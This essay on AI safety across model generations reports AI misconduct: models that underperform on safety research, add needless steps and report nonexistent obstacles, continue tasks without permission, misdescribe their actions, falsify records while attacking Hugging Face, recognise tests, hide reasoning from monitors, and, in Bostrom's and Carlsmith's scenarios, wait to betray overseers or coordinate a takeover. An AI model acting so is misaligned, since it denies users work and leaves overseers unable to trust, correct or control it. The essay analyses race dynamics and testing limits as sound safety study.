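OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but by 28 September it had shelved the model because of its own safety tests. Mint, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, says the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

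According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, a model that stops too readily is not much use for long, difficult tasks, but a more persistent one is more likely to continue past a limit it should respect. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been given impossible tasks, and METR describes the internal model among them as highly persistent. So training that makes a new model more useful can also bring back a fault that developers had reduced in the previous one.

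OpenAI intended to find the cause and to use the same underlying model for later versions, with further training to reward the correct behaviour. In one sense its safeguards worked, because the company never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. But comparisons of released models leave that model out, just as records of mature rockets leave out abandoned designs, so they may make improvement look smoother than it does to developers.

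Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did reach the public. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it does what people intend. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and less resistant to jailbreaks until OpenAI adjusted it. Thezvi argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because newer models are better at recognising tests and are given harder work. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much recognising tests raises the models' scores.

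A new model can also fail in a way that its predecessor did not. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra did AI safety research poorly. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that they then gave it matched coding tasks with two different descriptions. Astra met about 16% of the hidden requirements on tasks described as AI capabilities work and about 10% on those described as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol did not show this difference.

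One of the researchers, Marcus Williams, said they had no evidence that Astra was underperforming as part of a strategy. He suggested that it treated the safety tasks as suspicious but avoided openly refusing them. Before the release, AISI had tested whether Astra would sabotage safety research and found no cases, so a developer that relied on that test alone would have missed the problem.

### Why it is hard to compare generations

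The way testers choose their requests can make a newer model look better than it is. Suppose two equally safe models each give harmful answers to a random tenth of a large set of requests. If testers keep only the requests that the older model answered badly, the older model will fail all of them and the newer one only about a tenth. Some of OpenAI's tests have this bias because the company designed the requests to make its earlier models fail, and it acknowledges that it expects those models to score lower.

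AISI's ten worst scenarios have the opposite bias, since the researchers picked them because Astra behaved badly in them. Results can also change when the same institute retests the same model. OpenAI's safety report cites an early AISI figure of 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%. AISI then made the simulation more realistic and published a rate of 29%, though it may also have counted attacks a little differently.

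Newer models also get longer tasks, which give them more chances to break a rule. If a model oversteps its authority once in every 1,000 actions, it will do so in about 2% of tasks that take 20 actions and about 39% of tasks that take 500. If a developer halved the risk in each action but gave the model much longer tasks, a larger share of them could still go wrong.

How much testers can see also matters. Developers and evaluators often read a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces while it works. Apollo could read Astra's but not Sol's, so it had to use GPT-5.5 for comparison instead when it measured how often Astra recognised a test. AISI's study of cheating found that models often broke a rule without mentioning it in their reasoning, and did not reliably admit it when asked.

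This raises a doubt about one of OpenAI's most encouraging results. Its monitor judged the simulated coding tasks by reading the models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be due to the monitor missing more. OpenAI thinks that highly destructive actions would be obvious even without the reasoning, so the doubt applies mainly to subtler ones.

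Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo found signs of this in the reasoning of 41% of Astra's runs, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks, the figures were 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

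A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects to be watched, or badly because it concludes that nothing in the test is real. AISI thinks the second effect may account for some of Astra's simulated attacks. If so, the 29.2% is a poor estimate of what Astra would do to real software developers. But that would not make Astra safe, because in earlier incidents other models attacked real systems that they mistook for simulations.

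### Fewer failures, but worse ones

The record of AI models partly supports the belief that first versions fail most often. Newer models make fewer false statements, resist manipulation better and cause fewer accidents in simulated office work. Developers have known about these failures for years and can measure and train against them, so the improvement looks like ordinary reliability growth. The evidence is mixed for unauthorised action by agents, which developers have had less time to study. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's tests but much worse in AISI's, and GPT-6.1 Astra was bad enough that OpenAI withheld it.

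Most of these measurements come from one company and cover models released within a single year, so they cannot establish a general law about AI. They are also failure rates per attempt, so they do not show whether the total number of failures is falling.

So far, newer models have been able to do more serious harm than the first ones. Tay could only post insults, but an agent in 2026 could break into a company. AISI points out that the harm from cheating could grow even if models cheat no more often, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

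A later AISI test shows how quickly ability can increase. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built with professional security protections and no deliberate way in. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never took control of the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a configuration error made the task easier than AISI had intended, but Sol still failed. If Sol and the Astra models broke their rules equally often, the Astra models could do damage that Sol could not.

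However, these models came after many earlier designs but had new abilities. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking ability, its label for a model that can find and exploit new security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The agents that attacked Hugging Face benefited from years of corrections to earlier models, but those corrections had mostly dealt with what the earlier models could do. Tay's developers, for example, never had to consider what hundreds of copies might do if they worked together.

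## Will whoever builds the first advanced system be the least careful?

Even a careful developer cannot know much about a new ability before some machine has it. Three arguments suggest that the first developer of an advanced system will also tend to misjudge or neglect its dangers. The timing argument is that people understand a new machine least when they first become able to build it. The race argument is that competition makes developers give up safety for speed. The third argument, the "unilateralist's curse", is that when many groups could go ahead with something risky, the one that does probably underestimates the danger.

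### Built as soon as anyone can build it

If many people want a machine, somebody will probably build it soon after it becomes possible, and anyone who built it later would know more. Similarly, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably about the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, since they filled that role by getting there first.

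The argument shows that the first builders know less than later ones would, but they may still know enough. It also assumes that people would learn something useful by waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that this was not true in 2023, when some people called for a pause, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks people can learn a great deal from today's models.

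If Amodei is right, understanding and ability grow together, and a developer that stops far short of dangerous abilities loses the chance to study them. His company sells these models, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible because the chatbots of 2023 could not have done anything like the attack on Hugging Face.

Amodei nevertheless wants to slow down, because he believes AI's abilities are now growing faster than our understanding of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) supports him on this, since in it the company admits that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's experience with earlier models should still help, because rockets failed most often when the companies building them had never built one before.

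### The race as a game

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the race argument into a simple mathematical game. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c − s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

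Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams don't care who wins when *e* = 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The calculation is easiest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own:

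1. All teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability *1/n*.
2. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*.
3. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *(1 − e)s*, a difference of *es*. The cut in safety therefore gains it *εes/µ*.
4. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε/n*.
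5. The gain and the cost balance when *s = µ/(en)*. If *µ* is at least *en*, cutting safety never pays, and every team chooses *s* = 1.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. Here *µ* equals *en*, so both teams are completely safe.

Now suppose each team learns its own capability but not its rival's. In this example, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x/2*, because a weak team knows it is probably behind and cuts its precautions to catch up. The stronger team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, and the chance of disaster is one in three.

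If each team knows both teams' capabilities, how safe the winner can be depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the stronger team leads by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. Its rival could then win by choosing a level just below 0.2, which would give it almost a 20% chance of success, whereas it gets nothing from losing. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3. In general, the leader chooses *s = Δ/e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 42%.

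The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because a team that knows nothing about capabilities expects that a small cut in safety will rarely change the result, but a team that knows a rival is just behind it knows that a small cut could decide the race. However, knowing every team's capability is sometimes less dangerous than knowing only one's own. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

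In this model, competition makes the winner less careful than it would have been without rivals, but not the least careful team. When teams don't know any team's capabilities, including their own, all are equally careful. When each team knows only its own capabilities, the most capable team wins and has taken the most precautions. When teams know everyone's capabilities, the winner is more careful than its closest rival.

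### What the model leaves out

The result depends on precautions slowing development. If customers and employees prefer careful companies, precautions may help a company win. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Those companies, he says, almost always become more interested in the practices. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but the model omits the incentive it describes.

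The teams also choose only once, so they cannot respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

Both firms race if the risk is low and hold back, even without a law, if it is high. In between, either outcome can last, so what happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

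Holding back can make both firms better off only if the yearly risk from racing is greater than the extra growth in profits that racing brings, roughly

*(1 − g)(α − β)*

Here *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If *α − β* is 10% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the threshold is 5% a year. At any risk below that, firms that cared only about profit would prefer to race together. The public might well disagree, because the harm to other people from a disaster would be much greater than the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms can sustain a slowdown more easily if they take some of that harm into account.

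The two analyses reach opposite conclusions about information. In a single round, knowing that a rival is close is a reason to cut corners, but in a long contest, being able to see what a rival is doing makes it safer to slow down. If firms in a long contest can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint becomes harder to maintain, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds. AI companies release models every few months and watch one another closely, so the long contest describes them better.

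Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If researchers need capable models to study, as Amodei argues, a pause would slow safety research too.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), how often players made unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and what their rivals did. Once the researchers accounted for these factors, players' general willingness to take risks did not significantly predict their later choices. A high personal risk reduced unsafe choices but did not eliminate them. This was only a game, but it suggests that a developer may be careless because it has fallen behind rather than because its leaders are reckless.

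### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous launch can become likely even when nobody is racing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes groups that all want only the common good and can each act alone. If every group follows its own judgement, some group will act more often than is best for everyone.

Suppose ten groups could each launch a system that is in fact dangerous. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one group launches is

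*1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40*

Although each group is right 95% of the time, the group that launches is always one that got it wrong. In this argument, unlike in the race model, the worst judge is the one that launches. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much.

The 40% figure assumes ten groups. With two groups it would be about 10%, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes the frontier as dominated by two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. But each company decides again with every new model, so two companies making five decisions each have as many chances to make a mistake as ten groups deciding once.

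Whether the groups make their mistakes independently matters even more. If all ten would make the same mistake, the chance of a launch is only 5%, the same as for a single group. AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably share some blind spots, which may be why OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had similar accidents with their hacking tests. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make a rival less likely to notice the problem.

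Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a group gives weight to what the others would decide instead of following only its own view. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record doesn't clearly support the principle. But most of that record concerns actions people could survive and correct, so it is weak evidence about a launch nobody could undo.

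### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In May 2025 the company relaxed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the relevant dangers didn't call for that protection, so the change is not clear evidence of competitive pressure.

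Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do, because if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

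Anthropic still promises to delay a dangerous model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

The promise about a lead closely resembles the race model, in which the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. But in the model, teams that know nothing about their rivals are the safest. Under Anthropic's policy, the promise applies only if the company has enough evidence about its rivals, and the company expects that it often won't.

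*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of Anthropic's revised policy by someone who had pushed for the change, notes that earlier versions always allowed the company to revise its commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. The old promise was therefore weaker than many people thought. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced a choice between pausing and falling behind. It changed its policy because it expected a race to force that choice.

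### Rivals agree to slow down, in principle

By July 2026, 1,171 employees of several AI companies had publicly stated in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research.

Amodei's September essay followed. He wrote that two things had changed his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

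1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. According to Yeni Safak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay, and Altman promised to give evaluators similar access. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they developed.

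These endorsements don't refute the race argument. A company that would lose by slowing down alone can sincerely want everyone to slow down together, and saying so takes little sacrifice. Letting evaluators in is stronger evidence, because it takes some sacrifice and makes hidden capabilities easier to detect.

Others doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that the rules would protect large companies from new competitors. That may be right, but in the race model fewer teams usually means less danger, so a plan that benefits the leaders can also reduce the risk.

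Enforcing a slowdown is harder. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In November, Amodei proposed a US law that would include limits on AI building its own successors. Such a law could bind American companies that refuse to cooperate, but not Chinese ones.

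### Can a leader afford to be careful?

A developer with a comfortable lead has much less reason to neglect safety. In the race model with *e* = 1, a lead of 1 is enough for complete safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the firms hold back, the leader moves a certain distance ahead of safety research and then pauses, while the follower keeps racing to catch up. The first company to reach a dangerous level of ability could therefore be the most cautious one in the industry.

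But the leader can wait only as long as its lead lasts. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay critical of Anthropic, quotes Amodei as writing in October that holding back one model had probably used up a large part of "a several-month model lead". In September he had hoped for an extra year or two to work on safety. A lead of several months could not provide that much time unless an agreement or a law also slowed the followers.

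The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leading developer pauses and a follower overtakes it. The first machine to reach the dangerous level would then come from the developer that refused to wait. In the model, convincing the follower that a catastrophe would be very harmful removes its incentive to race ahead, but restricting its supply of chips does not.

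Trying to take the lead in order to develop AI carefully can also backfire. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead makes others race harder. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, which leaves less time for safety research before anyone reaches a dangerous level of capability.

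## Can people learn from early failures before one that cannot be undone?

More time for safety research helps only if what people learn from weak systems still applies to dangerous ones. People can check this with most machines, because a dangerous version eventually fails and somebody investigates. Engineers worked out why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell, and federal investigators worked out why an Uber car hit Elaine Herzberg. Some researchers think the first sufficiently capable AI could fail in a way that leaves nobody to investigate.

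### The first critical try

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the best-known version of this argument in 2022, in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that people will at some point run an AI that could kill everybody if it tried, which he calls the "first critical try". If its builders have not given it acceptable aims by then, they will never get to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky believes that people could solve the problem in principle, and that with unlimited attempts they would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. But he writes that "when a failed guess kills literally everyone, that is harder" (quoted in Carlsmith 2024, *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*).

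Yudkowsky wrote in his original list that experiments on weaker systems have some use, but many readers took "one shot" to mean that they are useless. In 2026 he wrote a long essay largely to correct this misreading, and he suggested calling the problem "irretrievability" instead.

Yudkowsky argues that an experiment everyone is sure to survive must use an AI that cannot kill everyone, but its lessons must then apply to an AI that can. An AI that reasons well may notice whether it has that power. He compares the experiment to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, because a borrower who repays the ten dollars may be honest or may be waiting for a sum worth stealing.

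He also expects some problems not to appear in weak systems. Researchers could try to produce these problems early, but they would have to foresee each one that could be fatal, reproduce it in a weak system and find a solution that still works in a strong one.

### Two lost spacecraft

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay uses two NASA missions to show how a project can be lost for good despite careful preparation.

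The Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Nobody could go and repair it, but its engineers had built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage the battery better. The update accidentally overwrote the program that aimed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. NASA never regained contact.

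Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, launched in September 1992. Eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, NASA lost contact with it. Investigators could not establish the cause, but the most likely explanation is that small amounts of fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during the flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the chemistry and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

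The Viking engineers could correct mistakes until they made one that destroyed their means of doing so. More checking on the ground might well have prevented this. With Mars Observer, the problem was that the tests did not match the conditions of the flight. An AI project could fail in either way. Developers plan to correct a faulty model by retraining it or switching it off, but if an AI interfered with those controls, they could no longer correct it. And tests on an AI that cannot take over may not show how it would behave once it could, just as tests on the ground did not show how Mars Observer would perform in flight.

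However, Yudkowsky picked his two failures to make a point, so they do not show how often such projects fail. Launch records are a better guide, and their early failure rates range from about 10% for experienced developers to about 70% for newcomers with new engines. Which rate is more relevant to AI depends on how much the first dangerous system differs from earlier ones.

NASA could also investigate the loss of a probe and build another, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, so the loss was permanent only for that mission. He uses the probes to argue that even serious engineers often fail when they get one attempt, and he thinks AI companies are much less serious than NASA and understand much less about how their machines work inside.

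### How much carries over?

The most influential reply to Yudkowsky's list came a week later, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try but rejects the idea that they cannot learn about it beforehand, and he accuses Yudkowsky of treating the two claims as the same. He points out that researchers already have small-scale examples of alignment failures to study, and standards for understanding a model's internal workings that they cannot yet meet but can work towards.

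Yudkowsky and his defenders answer that he never denied this. Readers of his 2026 essay noticed that the two sides were partly addressing different questions, since one was asking whether people can learn anything from weaker systems and the other whether they can learn enough. One reader compared the dispute to a discussion about whether an artist will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, in which somebody objects that selling paintings brings in money.

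The disagreement is therefore about degree. Christiano is more hopeful for two main reasons. He expects developers to train AI continuously as it gradually becomes more intelligent, so they will not have to carry any method across one huge leap from weak systems to strong ones. He also expects AI to become useful for safety research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He argues that by the time AI can double the speed of AI research in general, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment work. He admits that this would not eliminate the problem.

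*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reappraisal of Yudkowsky's list by a writer who is not an alignment researcher, finds that the last four years of progress fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. Companies have released a series of gradually better models, with no sudden leap so far. The safety methods used on GPT-5.2 have to work on GPT-5.4, which is a much smaller step than going straight from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4.

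A commenter on the reappraisal replies that danger can rise suddenly even when ability rises gradually. A series of models might all be harmless because none of them can fool its testers. The next model, only slightly better, could fool them, then tamper with the training of its successors and copy itself elsewhere.

A cautious lender might start by lending ten dollars and double the loan each time the borrower repays it. After 27 doublings the loan is more than a billion dollars, although no loan was more than twice the one before. An honest borrower would repay every loan, but a dishonest one would repay only until keeping the money seemed worth more than getting the next loan, and the lender could not tell from earlier repayments when that would be. Small steps help when the thing being measured changes gradually, but a decision to stop cooperating may be sudden.

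One generation of models can be enough to cross a particular threshold. The Astra models could take over AISI's simulated company network, which GPT-5.6 Sol could not do. But those tests measured ability, and it matters most here whether a model's aims change as its options do.

The evidence on Christiano's second reason is also mixed. Commenters on the reappraisal disagree about how useful today's models are for alignment research. Some cite published results in which automated researchers made progress on well-defined safety problems. Others consider such problems too easy to be representative, because answers to the hardest alignment questions can't be checked quickly. GPT-6 Astra did worse at coding tasks when they were described as safety research, so a model can be less helpful in this field than its general ability suggests.

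Christiano concedes that companies have no commercial need to solve alignment until it is too late, even if they could learn everything necessary from weaker systems. People usually solve technical problems because their failures force them to. A bridge that falls down is useless, but a company can build a profitable AI without solving alignment. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists.

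### Getting hard things right the first time

Carlsmith points out that a critical try is not necessarily frightening. If a new bottle of water contained a deadly poison, someone who took a sip would not get to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because the water is almost certainly fine. An irreversible failure is alarming only if there is a reasonable chance of it, and having only one attempt is not by itself evidence about whether people will succeed.

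He also notes that people sometimes get complicated things right on the first attempt, such as the moon landing. They generally do it by practising in similar situations with lower stakes until they have good reason to be confident. In his view, the core worry about AI is that no such practice is possible. This is a separate claim and needs its own argument. The best argument for it is that an AI might actively work against attempts to learn about its motives, a problem the planners of the moon landing did not face.

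*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* cites two other successes. Engineers do not build the same bridge a hundred times before they let anyone cross it, and the physicists who built the first atomic bomb satisfied themselves that it would not ignite the atmosphere before they detonated it. But the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge also had blueprints and an accepted theory. Their bridge fell because the theory neglected how wind can make a bridge move, although wind had already destroyed earlier bridges. The physicists' work on the atmosphere is a better precedent, but it answered a narrow question about physical processes they could calculate, and nobody can yet do a similar calculation for an AI's motives.

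Yudkowsky argues that good engineers refuse a project when nobody knows what a working design would look like. A space mission starts from a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and nearly all the effort goes into making it work in practice. The same engineers would refuse to make a contagious virus that stops people from ageing, because they would have no such design to start from. He thinks safe superintelligence is at that stage. This seems a fair description of current knowledge, but it is a reason not to build the system yet, rather than a reason to expect every attempt to fail.

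His third example, France's defeat in 1940 behind the Maginot Line, unintentionally shows that having only one attempt tells us little about whether it will succeed. France had only one chance to defend itself, but Germany's attack was the same kind of gamble, and it succeeded.

### What a clean record can prove

Developers hope to practise on weaker systems until they have good reason for confidence. How much confidence can they get from tests in which nothing goes wrong?

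Suppose a developer runs 300 trials and sees no failures. If each trial had a chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record would be

*(1 − p)^300*

If a system fails in about 1% of trials, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is about 5%. With any higher failure rate, that chance is smaller, so after such a record a statistician would say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. To show in the same way that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean trials.

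A failure rate of one per cent would be good for a chatbot but far too high for a machine that could kill everybody. The bigger difficulty is that the bound applies only if the next trial resembles the first 300 in the ways that matter. If it doesn't, running more trials of the old kind will not help. Chernobyl's reactor had run normally for years before it exploded during an unusual safety test.

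The first critical try has to differ in some respects from everything before it, because the AI will have an option that no earlier AI had. That difference may not matter, but the 300 trials cannot show whether it does.

### An AI that waits

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how a good safety record could mislead a society. In his scenario, driverless cars crash less often as their software gets smarter, and military robots hit fewer bystanders as their aim improves. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. They have real data to support this, while the people who predict catastrophe have none and have been wrong before.

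A group of researchers then builds a much more general AI. They test it in a closed environment, where it behaves well, and better as they make it smarter, so they give it more freedom. But the AI has been behaving well because it is weak and understands that its builders would shut it down if it acted against them. Once it is strong enough to win, it stops cooperating. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

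The first half of the scenario is fairly familiar. Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, and newer chatbots make fewer false statements than older ones. It is right to infer that smarter systems are safer when accidents are caused by a lack of ability, because a car that recognises pedestrians more reliably will hit fewer of them. The inference is wrong only if the danger comes from the system's aims.

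An example with invented numbers shows what testing does in such a case. Suppose a developer thinks a new AI has a 60% chance of being safe, a 30% chance of being unsafe but clumsy, and a 10% chance of waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. The clumsy AI would misbehave in 2% of tests, and the waiting one would never misbehave in a test. The new AI then passes 300 tests in a row.

| Type of AI | Probability before the tests | Probability after 300 clean tests |
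|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 86% |
| Unsafe and clumsy | 30% | 0.1% |
| Waiting for an opportunity | 10% | 14% |

The tests were worth doing, because they almost ruled out the clumsy type and made it much more likely that the AI is safe. But they also raised the probability of the patient type, which is the most dangerous, because patient systems pass every test as well as safe ones do. More tests of the same kind would leave that probability at 14%. To reduce it, the developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as evidence about the AI's aims from its internal workings.

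Real systems may not be so hard to catch. An AI might try to deceive people before it is good at deception, which would give them a chance to notice and study the problem. METR found falsified records among the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so people already catch some deception. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that the failures people catch come from systems that were bad at hiding them.

Christiano argues that training works against an AI that hides its abilities. Developers constantly reward impressive results, so a model that holds back will tend to lose out to one that does not, and developers will see slightly less impressive feats before dangerous ones. This is a good reason to doubt that a superhuman AI will appear without warning. The argument is less reassuring about aims, because an AI could show all its abilities and still conceal how it would use them.

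Yudkowsky also warned that an AI's first successful deception might hide later problems. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. He argued that solving it would let them see the remaining problems, and that they would be doomed anyway if they failed. The 2026 reappraisal, which mostly sides with Christiano, argues that he misread Yudkowsky on this point, because Yudkowsky had already acknowledged that people could produce such problems early and study them.

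An AI attempting a takeover would also face a first critical try, because it would never have done this before and could not rehearse against real governments. An AI that its developer will replace within a few months cannot wait indefinitely for better odds, so it might try early and fail. That would be a warning shot, a harmful but survivable failure that alerts people to a larger danger. But people could survive a failed takeover and still be unable to prevent the next one.

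Nobody knows whether training produces AI that only pretends to be aligned. Carlsmith observes that people may be quite unsure whether a system is pretending, even if their training methods would never produce that pretence. In that case the first critical try would succeed no matter how clumsy its builders were. If alignment failures mostly produce AI that games its tests or pursues muddled aims, with no plan to seize power, people should be able to survive many of these failures and make corrections.

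### Four ways to be able to take over

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a single AI becomes powerful enough to defeat everyone. Carlsmith examines this assumption by distinguishing four kinds of "decisive strategic advantage", which roughly means the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. Each kind has its own first critical try.

| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | How hard it is to avoid |
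|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI, without help from others | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| Coordination | A set of AIs that are able to act together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | A set of AIs that all seek power at about the same time, without a plan | Harder still, because cutting their communications is not enough |
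| Long-term correlation | A set of AIs that seek power separately over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to deal with each case |

Stories about AI usually involve the first kind. Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure no single AI ever reaches that position, and that it is at least possible they will succeed. They would have to keep power widely spread and continue improving their defences. This would be difficult if one AI could improve itself very quickly, which is why he finds some versions of an intelligence explosion so frightening.

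He counts copies of an AI as a single agent if they share a history and have the same goals for the world. So a company that runs a million copies of one model may have one potential opponent rather than a million that keep one another in check.

Preventing the first kind of advantage can create the second. To stop a superhuman AI from hacking into computers, people might need a second superhuman AI to defend the computers, and perhaps a third to supervise both. No single system could then take over, but together they might. People could reduce this danger by using tools that have no goals, or by preventing the AIs from communicating freely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages although OpenAI meant them to work alone, so keeping much more capable systems apart may be difficult.

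Many AIs could try to seize power at about the same time without communicating. A war or natural disaster could give them all a good opportunity at once. One AI's visible attempt could also prompt others to join in, either because they expect it to win or because its failure would weaken their own position. If the attempts came six months apart instead of a few days apart, people might regain full control after each one.

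The scheme makes the phrase "first critical try" less precise than it seems. Each new system might have only a slightly better chance of winning than the last, so there may never be a moment when one suddenly acquires a decisive advantage. Carlsmith also notes that people will not necessarily know when the first critical try is happening, whereas everybody knows which flight of a rocket is the first.

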